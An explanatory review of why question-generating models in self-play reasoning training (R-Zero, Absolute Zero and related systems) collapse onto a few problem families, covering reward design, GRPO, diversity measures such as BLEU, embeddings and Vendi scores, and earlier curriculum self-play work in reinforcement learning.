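# Why question-generating models collapse onto a few problem types in self-play training

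## How a questioner and a solver train each other

Self-play training for reasoning models improves a language model on problems that no person wrote. A questioner writes problems, usually in mathematics or programming, and a solver tries to solve them. The solver gets a reward for correct answers, and the questioner gets one for problems of medium difficulty, which the solver gets right some of the time. The two roles may belong to separate models or to one model that alternates between them. Papers also call the questioner a challenger, proposer, conjecturer or teacher. In each round, the questioner updates and writes a new set of problems, and then the solver trains on that set.

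In several of these systems, the questioner settles within a handful of rounds on a few kinds of problem, which it repeats with new names and numbers. Solvers that improved in the early rounds also tend to get worse in the later ones. Other faults, such as flawed problems and wrong answer keys, appear in the same rounds, so the timing alone doesn't show that the repetition causes the decline.

### Why a fixed set of problems runs out

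In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring outputs more probable. For mathematics, the scoring rule can be a program that compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. Language models pick each next word partly at random, which is called sampling, so the same model can reach different answers when it attempts a problem several times. The pass rate is the share of sampled answers that the program marks correct, so a solver that gets six of ten right has a pass rate of 0.6 on that problem.

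Many of the systems use an algorithm called GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. It samples a group of answers to one problem and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the solver gives four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 1.5, and each wrong answer has −0.5. The update raises the probability of the words in the right answer and lowers that of the words in the others. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs no second network to estimate how much reward to expect, because it compares each answer with the others in the group.

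The usual form of GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes each output than the reference model does. It is zero when the two models agree. The objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) subtracts a multiple of this quantity, so a change in behaviour improves the objective only if it adds more reward than penalty.

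GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *ThinkPrior* (2026), a method for choosing training problems, calls these silent groups. For a pass rate *p* and a group of *G* answers, the chance of a silent group is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight answers per problem, this is less than 1% at a pass rate of 0.5 but about 66% at 0.05 or 0.95. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the same calculation to define a middle band of pass rates, from 0.2 to 0.8, in which at least 83.2% of groups should provide a signal.

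A fixed set of problems drifts out of that band as the model improves. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) describes how optimisation stalls when the model has mastered a set and its accuracy is high. Sets that are too hard also fall outside the band. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard set, even though one success in sixteen tries counted as solving a problem. Small sets may stop being useful soonest. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a GRPO run on 30 prompts, each used about 80 times. The model showed no learning until the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000 prompts. They plausibly attribute the failure to silent groups, but they did not count them.

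People could keep writing harder problems for the solver, but *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) points out that collecting good questions takes a lot of labour, even for methods that need no answer key. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that problems set by people may have little to offer a system that exceeds human ability. A questioner whose reward depends on the current solver could avoid both difficulties, since its problems can get harder as the solver gets better.

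### One round of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) built the loop that much of the later work on questioner collapse starts from. It begins with two copies of one model, such as Qwen3-4B-Base, and makes one the questioner and the other the solver.

The questioner trains first, while the solver's weights stay frozen. Each time, the questioner receives the same instruction to write one new, non-trivial competition problem, from any field of mathematics, that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The instruction does not favor any topic. The frozen solver then answers each problem ten times. R-Zero has no answer key, so it cannot compute a pass rate. Instead, it uses the agreement rate *s*, the share of the ten answers that match the most common one.

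The agreement rate sets the difficulty reward:

difficulty reward = min(*s*, 1 − *s*)

The reward is 0 when all ten answers agree and peaks at 0.5 when exactly half of them do. R-Zero writes it as 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, which is the same function doubled. The doubling alone makes no difference to GRPO, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for wording that a question shares with others in its batch.

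GRPO treats the questioner's problems just as it treats a solver's answers. Suppose a group of four questions has agreement rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Their difficulty rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and their advantages are about −1.05, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.05. The update makes questions like the last two more likely and those like the first two less likely. R-Zero also applies a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. In Huang and colleagues' formula, the penalty compares the questioner with its previous version. Such a penalty makes each update smaller, but it does not keep the questioner close to its starting point over many rounds.

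After five updates, the questioner is frozen in turn and writes 8,000 candidate problems. The solver answers each problem ten times, and a filter removes those on which its answers agree too much or too little. Huang and colleagues kept a problem if between three and seven of the ten answers matched. Two later papers that build on the loop, *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), give the range as 0.3 to 0.8. The majority answer to each remaining problem becomes its pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. The solver then trains for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

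In a made-up example, the questioner asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. Six of the solver's ten answers are 401. Three are 467, which includes the numbers divisible by both, and one is 533, which counts those numbers twice. The agreement rate is 0.6, so the questioner's difficulty reward is min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4, and the problem passes the filter with 401 as its pseudo-label. During its own training, the solver produces five fresh answers. Suppose three are 401. Each of those has an advantage of about 0.73, and the other two have about −1.10, so the solver shifts toward 401. If nine of ten answers agree the next time the problem comes up, the difficulty reward is only 0.1 and the filter removes the problem.

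The right answer is 401. If six of the ten answers had been 467, every number in the example would have been the same, but the solver would have trained toward the wrong answer. An agreement rate measures how divided the solver is, so it is a fair guide to difficulty only if the majority is usually right. The filter gives some protection, because very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or ill-posed problem. When Huang and colleagues turned the filter off, the solver's mathematics average fell by 1.72 points and its score on general reasoning tests fell by 4.46 points.

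The loop improved the solver over three rounds. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.57 to 49.93. A solver trained on problems from an untrained questioner reached only 45.01, so training the questioner accounts for a good part of the gain on this model. The difference was smaller for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 53.72 with a trained questioner and 52.10 with an untrained one.

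Two arguments support a reward that peaks at one half. Huang and colleagues cite a result that sets a lower bound on the distance between the current solver and the best attainable one. The bound is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.5. *Learning on the Job* (2025) derives the same peak from GRPO, where the average size of an advantage in a very large group is greatest at a pass rate of 50%. Neither argument calls for a sharp peak, however. The average size of an advantage is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so at a pass rate of 0.2 it is still 80% of its maximum. R-Zero's difficulty reward at an agreement rate of 0.2 is only 40% of its maximum. The questioner therefore has a much stronger incentive to hit the exact middle than the solver's learning seems to require.

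### Absolute Zero and the true answer

Zhao and colleagues replace the majority vote with the output of running a computer program. One model plays both roles, and each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. In the simplest kind of task, the model first acts as questioner and writes a program and an input. A Python executor runs the program and records the output. The model then acts as solver and has to predict the output from the program and the input. If the program adds up the even numbers in a list and the input is [3, 4, 10], the correct answer is 14, even if most of the solver's attempts give a different number.

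Two other kinds of task hide different parts. In one, the solver sees the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output; any input that works is accepted. In the other, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program, which the executor then tests on examples the solver has not seen. Before a task enters training, the executor checks that the program runs without error, uses no packages listed as unsafe, and gives the same output when run twice. The questioner also sees a few earlier tasks, with an instruction to write something different.

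The executor makes a real pass rate available, and the questioner's reward, which Zhao and colleagues call the learnability reward, depends on it directly:

learnability reward = 0 if the pass rate is 0 or 1, and 1 − pass rate otherwise

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. As written, however, the formula gives the most to tasks that the solver almost never gets right, just short of those it never does. Chen and colleagues use a blunter rule for arithmetic and algebra. There the questioner earns 1 unless the solver's answers are all the same or all different, and the majority answer again stands in for the truth. The three rewards differ a good deal for a solver that answers ten times:

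| Pass rate or agreement rate | Huang and colleagues (agreement) | Zhao and colleagues (pass rate) | Chen and colleagues (agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, which gives six averages in all. This differs from GRPO, which compares answers to a single problem. Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way, using only code tasks it generated itself, raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1.

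Sharing one model between the roles works less well without an executor to determine the correct answer. When Huang and colleagues tried this in R-Zero, the shared model's score peaked at 47.31 after the first round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth. The version with two models rose to 49.12 in the third round before it also declined. The shared model's pseudo-labels were also less accurate from the start (63.4% against 71.0%). Huang and colleagues suspect overconfidence, meaning that a model's answers to a problem it wrote agree with each other too readily.

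An executor can check whether a program runs and what it returns, but not whether the questioner has already written many programs like it. A difficulty reward doesn't detect this repetition either, because it depends only on the solver's answers to one problem.

### Problem families and questioner collapse

A problem family is a set of problems with the same underlying construction and the same task, whatever their wording or numbers. This definition follows the instructions that Li, Huang and colleagues gave a language model for sorting R-Zero's questions. Under those instructions, changing a problem's defining conditions or what it asks for creates a new family if this alters the underlying exercise, but changing its constants, notation or story does not. Sharing a topic, such as probability, is not enough to put two problems in the same family. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues give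 the example of a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels, which have the same solution but share hardly any words.

Questioner collapse is the concentration of a questioner's output on a few such families over training. Imagine a questioner that, in its first round, writes a problem about tangent circles, one about seating guests at a table, one about drawing coloured balls and one about the divisors of a large number. By the fifth round it produces these:

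- A sequence starts at 3, and each term is twice the previous one plus 5. What remainder does the 2,026th term leave on division by 7?
- A culture starts with 4 cells. Every hour the number triples and then 2 more cells arrive. What is the last digit of the count after 100 hours?
- Let *f*(0) = 1 and *f*(*n* + 1) = 5*f*(*n*) − 3. Find the remainder when *f*(500) is divided by 11.

A last digit is the remainder after dividing by 10, so in all three problems the solver applies a "multiply, then add" rule many times and reports a remainder. Someone comparing them by shared words would count three different problems, and each might split the solver's answers evenly. In an R-Zero run, Li, Huang and colleagues found that the five largest families grew from 17.0% of the solver's training questions in round one to 69.0% in round five.

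Papers also use the word "collapse" for a loss of variety in a solver's answers to a given problem. A solver that trains on its own majority answers can come to reach the same answer by the same route nearly every time. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an added reward for reasoning that differs from the solver's other attempts. This form of collapse can happen without a questioner, on a fixed set of problems written by people, and a questioner can collapse while its solver still gives varied answers.

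"Model collapse" usually refers to the decay of models trained on text that earlier models wrote. A finite sample of such text contains too few rare cases, a model that imitates it produces even fewer, and over successive models these cases gradually disappear. Huang and colleagues raise this as a possible reason for R-Zero's later decline, but they did not test it. R-Zero's questioner, however, learns from scores rather than by imitating earlier questions. It samples questions, a frozen solver's answers determine their scores, and five updates per round make the high-scoring questions more likely.

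## What the collapse looks like and how it is measured

*Questioning the Questions* has the clearest count of questioner collapse, from an audit of R-Zero. Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and drew 200 questions at random from the solver's training set in each of the first five rounds. The share of questions in the five largest problem families rose from 17.0% to 69.0%. Each share has a standard error of about three percentage points, so luck in the draw can't explain the rise.

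A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, grouped the questions into families. It started with an empty list of families and took the questions one at a time, assigning each to an existing family or starting a new one. For each new family, it wrote a short description of the setup and the task. That description and the family's first question stayed fixed until the end of the pass. The model was given only the text of the questions, without labels for their round or training method.

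The order of the questions can affect the results of this kind of sorting, because a borderline question may join a family already on the list but start its own if it comes up first. Li, Huang and colleagues therefore sorted the same 200 questions from scratch in three random orders and averaged the results. Averaging does not correct a constant tendency to draw families too broadly or too narrowly, but that tendency would affect every round, so it is a poor explanation for a fourfold rise.

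All of these questions had already passed R-Zero's agreement filter, so the audit measures how narrow the solver's training became. Some of the narrowing could come from the filter rather than the questioner.

In a separate sample of 200 filtered questions from round five, the three largest families held 59.5%. Li, Huang and colleagues compared these families with the clusters used by R-Zero's repetition penalty, which groups questions by shared wording. The largest family was spread over 22 of those clusters. The researchers illustrate the problem with two questions that build the same sequence and ask for the same computation on it, but differ in their wording and in how they number the terms. In an invented example, one question starts a sequence at *a*₀ and asks for *a*₉₉, while the other starts the same sequence at *b*₁ and asks for the hundredth term.

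Splitting a family this way reduces the penalty for repetition. R-Zero penalizes each question by its cluster's share of the batch. Suppose one family makes up 44% of a batch. If all its questions fall in one cluster, each gets a penalty of 0.44, which nearly cancels the highest possible difficulty reward of 0.5. If they are split evenly among 22 clusters, the penalty for each is only 0.02.

### Repetition within a round and across rounds

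*R-Diverse* gives examples of the repeated questions. Three ask how many arrangements of the letters in MATHEMATICS keep the vowels apart, and differ only in phrasing. Another three ask for the smallest *n* such that *n*, *n* + 1 and *n* + 2 are divisible by three given numbers respectively (3, 4 and 5 in one version; 5, 7 and 11 in another). A third set is about painting a row of houses so that adjacent houses have different colours. One version has ten houses and three colours, and the other has twenty numbered houses, ten colours and a mayor who assigns them.

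Li, He and colleagues tracked such repetition over R-Zero's rounds with two measures. Within-round repetition is the average similarity between pairs of questions from the same round. Cross-round repetition compares each new question with a bank of questions from earlier rounds, averaging the question's similarity to its nearest match with its mean similarity to the whole bank. Both measures compare programs that solve the questions rather than the questions' wording.

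Both kinds of repetition rose steadily while R-Zero's repetition penalty fell. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so a question from round two can reappear in round four without being penalized.

Some of the cross-round rise may be due to the growing bank, since even an unchanged questioner's new questions would tend to have closer matches among a larger set of earlier ones. The within-round curve does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the questions became more alike.

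Li, He and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each new question with its three nearest matches from the bank and asked whether the new question was a duplicate. The share of duplicates in R-Zero rose from 71% to 84%. The growing bank may have contributed to this increase too, but a growing bank does not always raise the share. The share fell from 59% to 53% when they trained a questioner with penalties for both kinds of repetition.

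The 84% is not comparable with the audit's 69%. GPT-4o was instructed to count two questions as duplicates if they use the same core method, such as modular arithmetic, and to lean toward "duplicate" when in doubt. GPT-5.6-Sol was instructed not to put two questions in one family just because they share a technique. A looser definition produces more duplicates from the same questions, so the change over the rounds is more informative than the level.

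A few well-chosen examples can also make the questioner look healthy. Li, He and colleagues show one counting problem from each round of R-Zero. The first is to count the ways to choose three members from a committee of ten. The round-five problem is to add up the inversions (pairs of numbers in the wrong order) over all permutations of ten numbers whose first five entries increase. These examples show that later rounds contain some more elaborate questions, but one question per round cannot show how common they are.

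### Word overlap

R-Zero compares questions using BLEU, a similarity score developed for machine translation. BLEU measures the proportions of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in one text that also occur in another. It combines the four proportions into a score between 0 and 1, which it lowers if the first text is shorter than the second. R-Zero uses 1 − BLEU as the distance between two questions and clusters questions that are close together.

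BLEU detects more repetition than its critics' examples suggest. Two of the three MATHEMATICS questions that Li, He and colleagues say could get past a BLEU filter share a run of fourteen words. By the standard formula, that pair scores between 0.6 and 0.7, depending on how punctuation is treated. The divisibility question with 3, 4 and 5 and the one with 5, 7 and 11 score between 0.7 and 0.8. With a cut-off distance of 0.5, each of these pairs would form a single cluster, but the two questions about houses would stay apart because they score only about 0.2. BLEU can therefore detect light rewording and changed numbers, at least in short questions, but it misses a problem retold with a new story or notation.

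A penalty on shared wording can also fail in the opposite way, by discouraging a question that would give the solver something new to do. For example, a question about arrangements with no two vowels adjacent and one about arrangements with all the vowels adjacent have nearly the same wording but need different calculations.

### Embeddings and solution programs

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two of these lists as vectors and compares their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Because the comparison does not depend on exact words, it can rate two questions as similar even when BLEU rates them as different.

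*S-BGM* (2026), a method for stabilising self-play, uses embeddings to sort questions into fixed clusters. It embeds the training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and divides them into clusters with the k-means algorithm. Each generated question then goes to the cluster with the nearest centre. After five rounds of R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, a few clusters held most of the questions and most of the others were nearly empty. This agrees with the audit, which sorted questions quite differently.

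The clusters stay fixed during training, so rounds are easy to compare. However, they correspond to sub-topics such as number theory or probability, which are much broader than problem families. A questioner that repeats one number-theory exercise fifty times could get the same result as one that writes fifty different exercises on that topic. Also, a question unlike anything in MATH still has to go into one of the existing clusters.

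Li, He and colleagues make a finer comparison using solution programs. A coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each question into a short Python function. They instruct it to move the numbers in the question into the function's default inputs, use neutral variable names like *x* and *y*, and leave out comments. A second model then embeds each program, and they compare the embeddings by cosine similarity. The two questions about houses can both become a function that leaves out the town and the mayor and multiplies the number of choices for the first house by the number for each later one. With *k* colours and *n* houses, that gives *k*(*k* − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ colourings.

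The accuracy of this measure depends on the translation from question to program. If the coding model solves two unrelated problems by trying every whole number in a loop, their programs may look alike. It can also solve two versions of one problem in different ways, which makes them look less alike than they are. For flawed questions, the model is instructed to work out the most likely intended problem and write a program for that, so a contradictory question can end up with the same program as a sound one. That is reasonable for detecting repetition, but it means the repetition score does not measure whether the questions make sense.

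The method also needs tasks that a program can represent, and Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work in areas that are hard to formalise. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes the loss of task diversity as an open research question in such areas, where questioners tend to favour clean, familiar tasks over rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors.

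A language model can compare tasks directly, without a program, as GPT-5.6-Sol did in the audit. It can recognise a retold problem and also notice when a small change in wording creates a different task. But its judgments depend on the instructions it is given, which account for the difference between the 84% and the 69%. It is also expensive, since comparing every pair in a sample of 200 would take 19,900 judgments. The audit avoided this by keeping a running list of families and comparing each question with one representative per family, though this makes the results depend somewhat on the order of the questions.

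### Uncertainty over the next word

Some papers track the questioner's entropy instead of comparing its finished questions. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words or word fragments, and it is zero if one continuation is certain. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that entropy fell during Absolute Zero training and was consistently higher in the questioner role than in the solver role. Entropy fell less when the questioner role was frozen. Li, He and colleagues found that the questioner's entropy stayed low in R-Zero.

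Entropy takes little compute to measure, and a fall can indicate that the output is becoming more predictable. However, it does not measure how many problem families the output covers. A questioner that writes only "multiply, then add" problems may still spread its probability across many constants, names and stories, so its entropy could be higher than that of a questioner that writes many kinds of problem in a standard style.

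### The effective number of types

Simply counting the families in a sample can hide a collapse, because a family with one question counts as much as a family with fifty. The effective number of types takes their sizes into account. If *p*ᵢ is the share of questions in family *i*, then

effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the family shares. The effective number is 10 if the questions are split evenly among ten families, and 1 if they all belong to one family.

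Suppose a questioner writes 100 questions in ten families. Before the collapse, each family has 10 questions. Afterwards, the largest has 55, the next two have 25 and 6, and the other seven have 2 each. All ten families still appear, but the effective number of families has fallen from 10 to 4.0.

The Vendi score extends this idea to questions that nobody has sorted into families. It takes a table of the similarity between every pair of questions, divides each entry by the number of questions, and uses the resulting table's eigenvalues in the formula instead of the family shares. According to *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), the score ranges from 1, when all the items are identical, to the number of items. If questions have a similarity of 1 within a family and 0 across families, the eigenvalues are the family shares, so the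 Vendi score equals the effective number of families.

Real similarity measures are never so tidy, and this matters a great deal. Suppose the measure looks at words, and the stories and phrasing vary so much that two questions from the same family have a similarity of only 0.2. Questions from different families still have a similarity of 0. The same collapse then looks much milder:

| Measure | Before | After |
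|---|---|---|
| Families present | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the five largest families | 50% | 90% |
| Effective number of families | 10 | 4.0 |
| Vendi score with word-based similarity | 88 | 77 |

The collapsed set still has the variety of 77 distinct questions out of 100 by the word-based score, so a high Vendi score is hard to interpret without knowing which similarity measure it uses.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), one of the more favourable reports on self-play, compared 300 problems from its self-play system, OPT-Zero, with 300 from the training corpus OptMATH-Train. The self-play problems were more diverse by Vendi score (244 against 178) and less similar to their nearest neighbours (0.32 against 0.56). Both measures use counts of words and word pairs, with rarer ones weighted more heavily. They are good evidence of varied wording, which is all the paper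 concludes from them, but they do not show how many kinds of optimisation problem the system wrote. The sample also combines problems from different rounds, so it cannot show whether variety rose or fell during training.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) tracked R-Zero's questioner for five rounds with several measures. For wording, it used Self-BLEU, which compares the questions in a set with one another using BLEU. For meaning, it used a Vendi score computed from text embeddings and a novelty rate, which is the share of questions whose cosine distance from every question in earlier rounds exceeds 0.3. It also estimated epiplexity, which is how much learnable structure the questions contain. The estimate uses minimum description length, which measures how compactly a model can encode the questions as it learns from them.

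Nearly all of what Dineen and colleagues call functional loss happened between the first and second rounds. The Vendi score, the epiplexity and the questioner's entropy then levelled off, and the standard measures of wording did not reveal the problem. The results are averages over three runs for each of two model sizes, so the early onset is unlikely to be specific to one run.

This timing does not quite match the steady rise in repetition that Li, He and colleagues found. One paper embeds the text of the questions, while the other embeds their solution programs. Dineen and colleagues also changed the loop by training the solver on the questioner's stated answer instead of the majority answer. Either difference could affect when the collapse appears. The evidence that R-Zero's questions become narrower is therefore stronger than the evidence about exactly when this happens.

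### A result that seems to point the other way

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen and colleagues found that problems written during training were more diverse than a set written beforehand. In the main version of their method, the questioner writes one problem per call and its weights update during training. For comparison, they had a model write 6,400 arithmetic problems before training, asking for 16 problems across a wide range of difficulty in each of 400 calls. The solver learned less from this set.

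Chen and colleagues compared diversity using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most, so that a plot can show the main differences between items. The problems written during training were more spread out on the plot. They suggest that an abstract request for variety may be hard for a model to follow, and that a reward tied to the solver's current ability gives it a more definite target.

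The result is a reason not to assume that problems written in advance are more varied. But training is not the only difference between the two sets. The questioner in training wrote its problems one at a time, while a fixed model wrote the advance set in groups of 16, from different instructions. A model that writes 16 problems in one reply has the earlier ones in its context and may continue their pattern. Isolating the effect of training would require a comparison with an untrained questioner that writes one problem per call from the same instructions.

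Chen and colleagues ran a version of the loop in which the questioner never updates, but they reported only its accuracy, not its diversity. The solver reached 93.4% on three-digit multiplication, compared with 94.8% when the questioner updated every five steps. This 1.4-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation across runs of the fixed version, which was 2.5 points. This suggests that much of the disadvantage of the question set written beforehand came from how the model wrote it, rather than from the lack of questioner training.

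The comparison also pools problems from across the training run. One sample problem from the start was 563 + 247 − 189, while one from step 20 combined division, brackets and a cube. If the questioner writes only short sums at first and only long expressions later, the pooled set will look varied even though the problems at each step are much alike. Testing for questioner collapse therefore requires measuring variety separately at each stage of training.

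The kind of collapse found in R-Zero is also less possible in arithmetic. Chen and colleagues told the questioner to write a three-digit arithmetic problem, so nearly every question asks for the value of an expression. R-Zero's questioner may use any field of mathematics, so it can lose whole kinds of problem that the arithmetic questioner was never told to write.

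## The same narrowing in earlier self-play curricula

Questioner collapse is older than self-play training for language models. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw it in two versions of their theorem-proving system in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, and they trace the training loop to two papers on navigation and control that first appeared in 2017. In those papers and their successors, a task is usually a place to reach or a maze to cross. Narrowing is easier to see in this work because researchers can often plot the tasks on a map instead of sorting them into families.

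### Asymmetric self-play

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of one agent in the same simulated environment. The questioner (Alice) sets a task by acting for a while and then stopping. In one form of the game, the solver (Bob) has to undo what the questioner did. In the other, the environment resets and the solver has to reach the state in which the questioner stopped.

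Both rewards depend on how many steps each agent takes:

questioner's reward = γ × max(0, solver's steps − questioner's steps)

solver's reward = −γ × solver's steps

Here γ is a scaling constant. If the solver fails, its step count is set to the number of steps left in the episode when the questioner stopped. Suppose the limit is 200 steps and the solver fails a task that took the questioner 10. The solver's count is 190, so the questioner earns 180γ. If the failed task had taken the questioner 40 steps, it would earn only 120γ. The questioner therefore earns the most from the shortest tasks that the solver can't do, which should keep the tasks just beyond the solver's ability.

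Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a simple enough environment this game teaches the solver to get from any state to any other as fast as possible. They assume that neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The questioner's reward must then be zero, because a positive reward would mean the solver could still get faster at some task. The solver also can't be slow on a task the questioner never sets, because the questioner could gain by setting it.

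The second step assumes that the questioner can switch to any task, even one it has rarely or never set. Sukhbaatar and colleagues point out in an appendix that real training changes the questioner only gradually. The questioner earns no reward for a task it never sets, so training doesn't make that task more likely. They add that the usual objective, average reward, favours the single hardest task for the solver over a range of hard ones.

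The researchers saw this narrowing in a run with a simulated swimming worm. The questioner's stopping points changed as the solver learned, but they favoured one direction, so the solver was mostly learning to swim that way. They suggest using several questioners and adding a training term to keep them from all behaving alike.

The narrow training still helped the worm with its real task, which was to collect apples and avoid bombs. With self-play, it began earning reward sooner than with two existing exploration methods, though it finished at about the same level as one of them. The solver also practised the real task directly, so only some of its experience came from the questioner.

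*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) trained the solver only on the questioner's goals. The questioner uses a simulated robot arm to move objects around a table, and the final arrangement becomes the solver's goal. The questioner's reward no longer depends on step counts. It earns 5 points if the solver fails and 0 if the solver succeeds. It also gets 1 point for any valid goal and loses 3 if an object ends up outside the permitted area.

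Plappert and colleagues report varied goals, not narrowing. The questioner learned to lift several blocks at once, and to build a tower and steady it with the arm. The solver learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks in test tasks it had never trained on. They give examples of the goals but do not count how many kinds there were, though the solver's success on such different tests is indirect evidence of variety.

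Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022) saw the same narrowing when they rebuilt the method as a baseline for their own system, CuSP (Curriculum Self Play), in *It Takes Four to Tango*. In one of their environments, each agent steers a point around a flat area. When the questioner received a reward of 1 if the solver failed and 0 otherwise, its goals converged on one corner and stayed there. The solver learned to reach that corner but did poorly on new goals.

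Du and colleagues then rewarded the questioner with the negative of the solver's reward at every step, so in this environment the questioner's reward increased with the solver's distance from the goal. The goals became more varied, even though the training algorithm was the same. The distance-based reward distinguishes between goals that the solver misses, whereas a success-or-failure reward scores them all the same.

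These results are compatible with the robotics paper's because the set-ups differ a good deal. Plappert and colleagues placed the objects at random at the start of each episode, so even a questioner that repeated its movements would produce somewhat different goals. They also had each agent play against past versions of its opponent in 20% of games. In the test by Du and colleagues, both agents always started from the centre. R-Zero is closer to that test, since its questioner starts from the same instruction every time.

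When Du and colleagues added walls to the area, the questioner's goals clustered against the walls even with the distance-based reward. A questioner that sets tasks by doing them can only set tasks it can do itself, so if it explores poorly, that limits what the solver practises.

### Goal GAN

The other 2017 paper, *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues), separates setting a goal from reaching it. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images, and the discriminator learns to tell these samples from real data. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real.

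In Goal GAN, each sample is a goal, such as a position in a maze. After each round of training, the goals that the solver reached between 10% and 90% of the time serve as the GAN's real data, and the generator learns to produce more like them. A third of the solver's goals in each round come from a store of earlier ones, so that the solver doesn't forget how to reach them. A goal enters this store only if it is more than a minimum distance from every goal already there, which keeps the store from filling with near-copies.

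Goal GAN's generator fills the role of the questioner, but it is meant to reproduce the whole set of suitable goals, whereas R-Zero scores each question separately. In a maze with several paths, Florensa and colleagues found that the generator tracked several separate groups of suitable goals at once, and that the solver's average success rate over all reachable positions rose from 1.4% to 98% in 100 rounds.

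Du and colleagues got a less favourable result with their own implementation of Goal GAN. In the area with walls, most of its goals stayed near the outer border. The method did well where most goals were about equally hard, as in reaching tasks, but struggled where some regions were much harder than others, as in walking far to the right. They suspect that the discriminator has trouble learning which goals are feasible when difficulty is so uneven. They show the bunching near the border only in a plot of goals from one environment, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the method did worse on the uneven tasks.

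### Designers of training environments

A questioner can also build the environment itself, an approach known as unsupervised environment design. It might place the walls of a maze or draw a racing track. If it were rewarded whenever the solver failed, it could build mazes with no way out.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, prevent this by adding a third agent. Their system, PAIRED, has a questioner (the "adversary"), a solver (the "protagonist") and an "antagonist", which attempts the same environments as the solver. The questioner's reward is an estimate of the solver's regret, meaning how much better it could have done:

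regret = antagonist's reward − solver's reward

Suppose an agent that reaches the exit of a maze in *T* steps earns 1 − *T*/250, and one that fails earns 0. An impossible maze gives a regret of 0, because the solver and the antagonist both fail. If only the antagonist gets out, in 25 steps, the regret is 0.9. If a longer maze takes it 100 steps, the regret is 0.6. As in the 2017 game, the questioner earns most from the easiest tasks that the solver still fails. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three agents reach an equilibrium in which the questioner and antagonist jointly play as well as they can, the solver's behaviour minimises its worst-case regret.

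Dennis and colleagues found that the mazes grew more complex during training, with more walls and longer paths. The solver got through Labyrinth, a hard test maze, in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for a solver trained against a questioner that simply minimised the solver's reward. The evidence of narrowing comes from later work.

Du and colleagues tried the regret reward on a task in which a robot throws a ball at a target. After 2,000 rounds, the questioner placed its targets only in the corners of the permitted area. Their full method, CuSP, has two solvers and two questioners. One questioner receives the first solver's reward minus the second's, and the other receives the second's minus the first's. Adding the second questioner improved results only slightly in the throwing task. The researchers also added an entropy bonus, which rewards each questioner for spreading its probability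 over more targets, and a memory of past goals with updated estimates of their regret. The targets then covered the area much more evenly.

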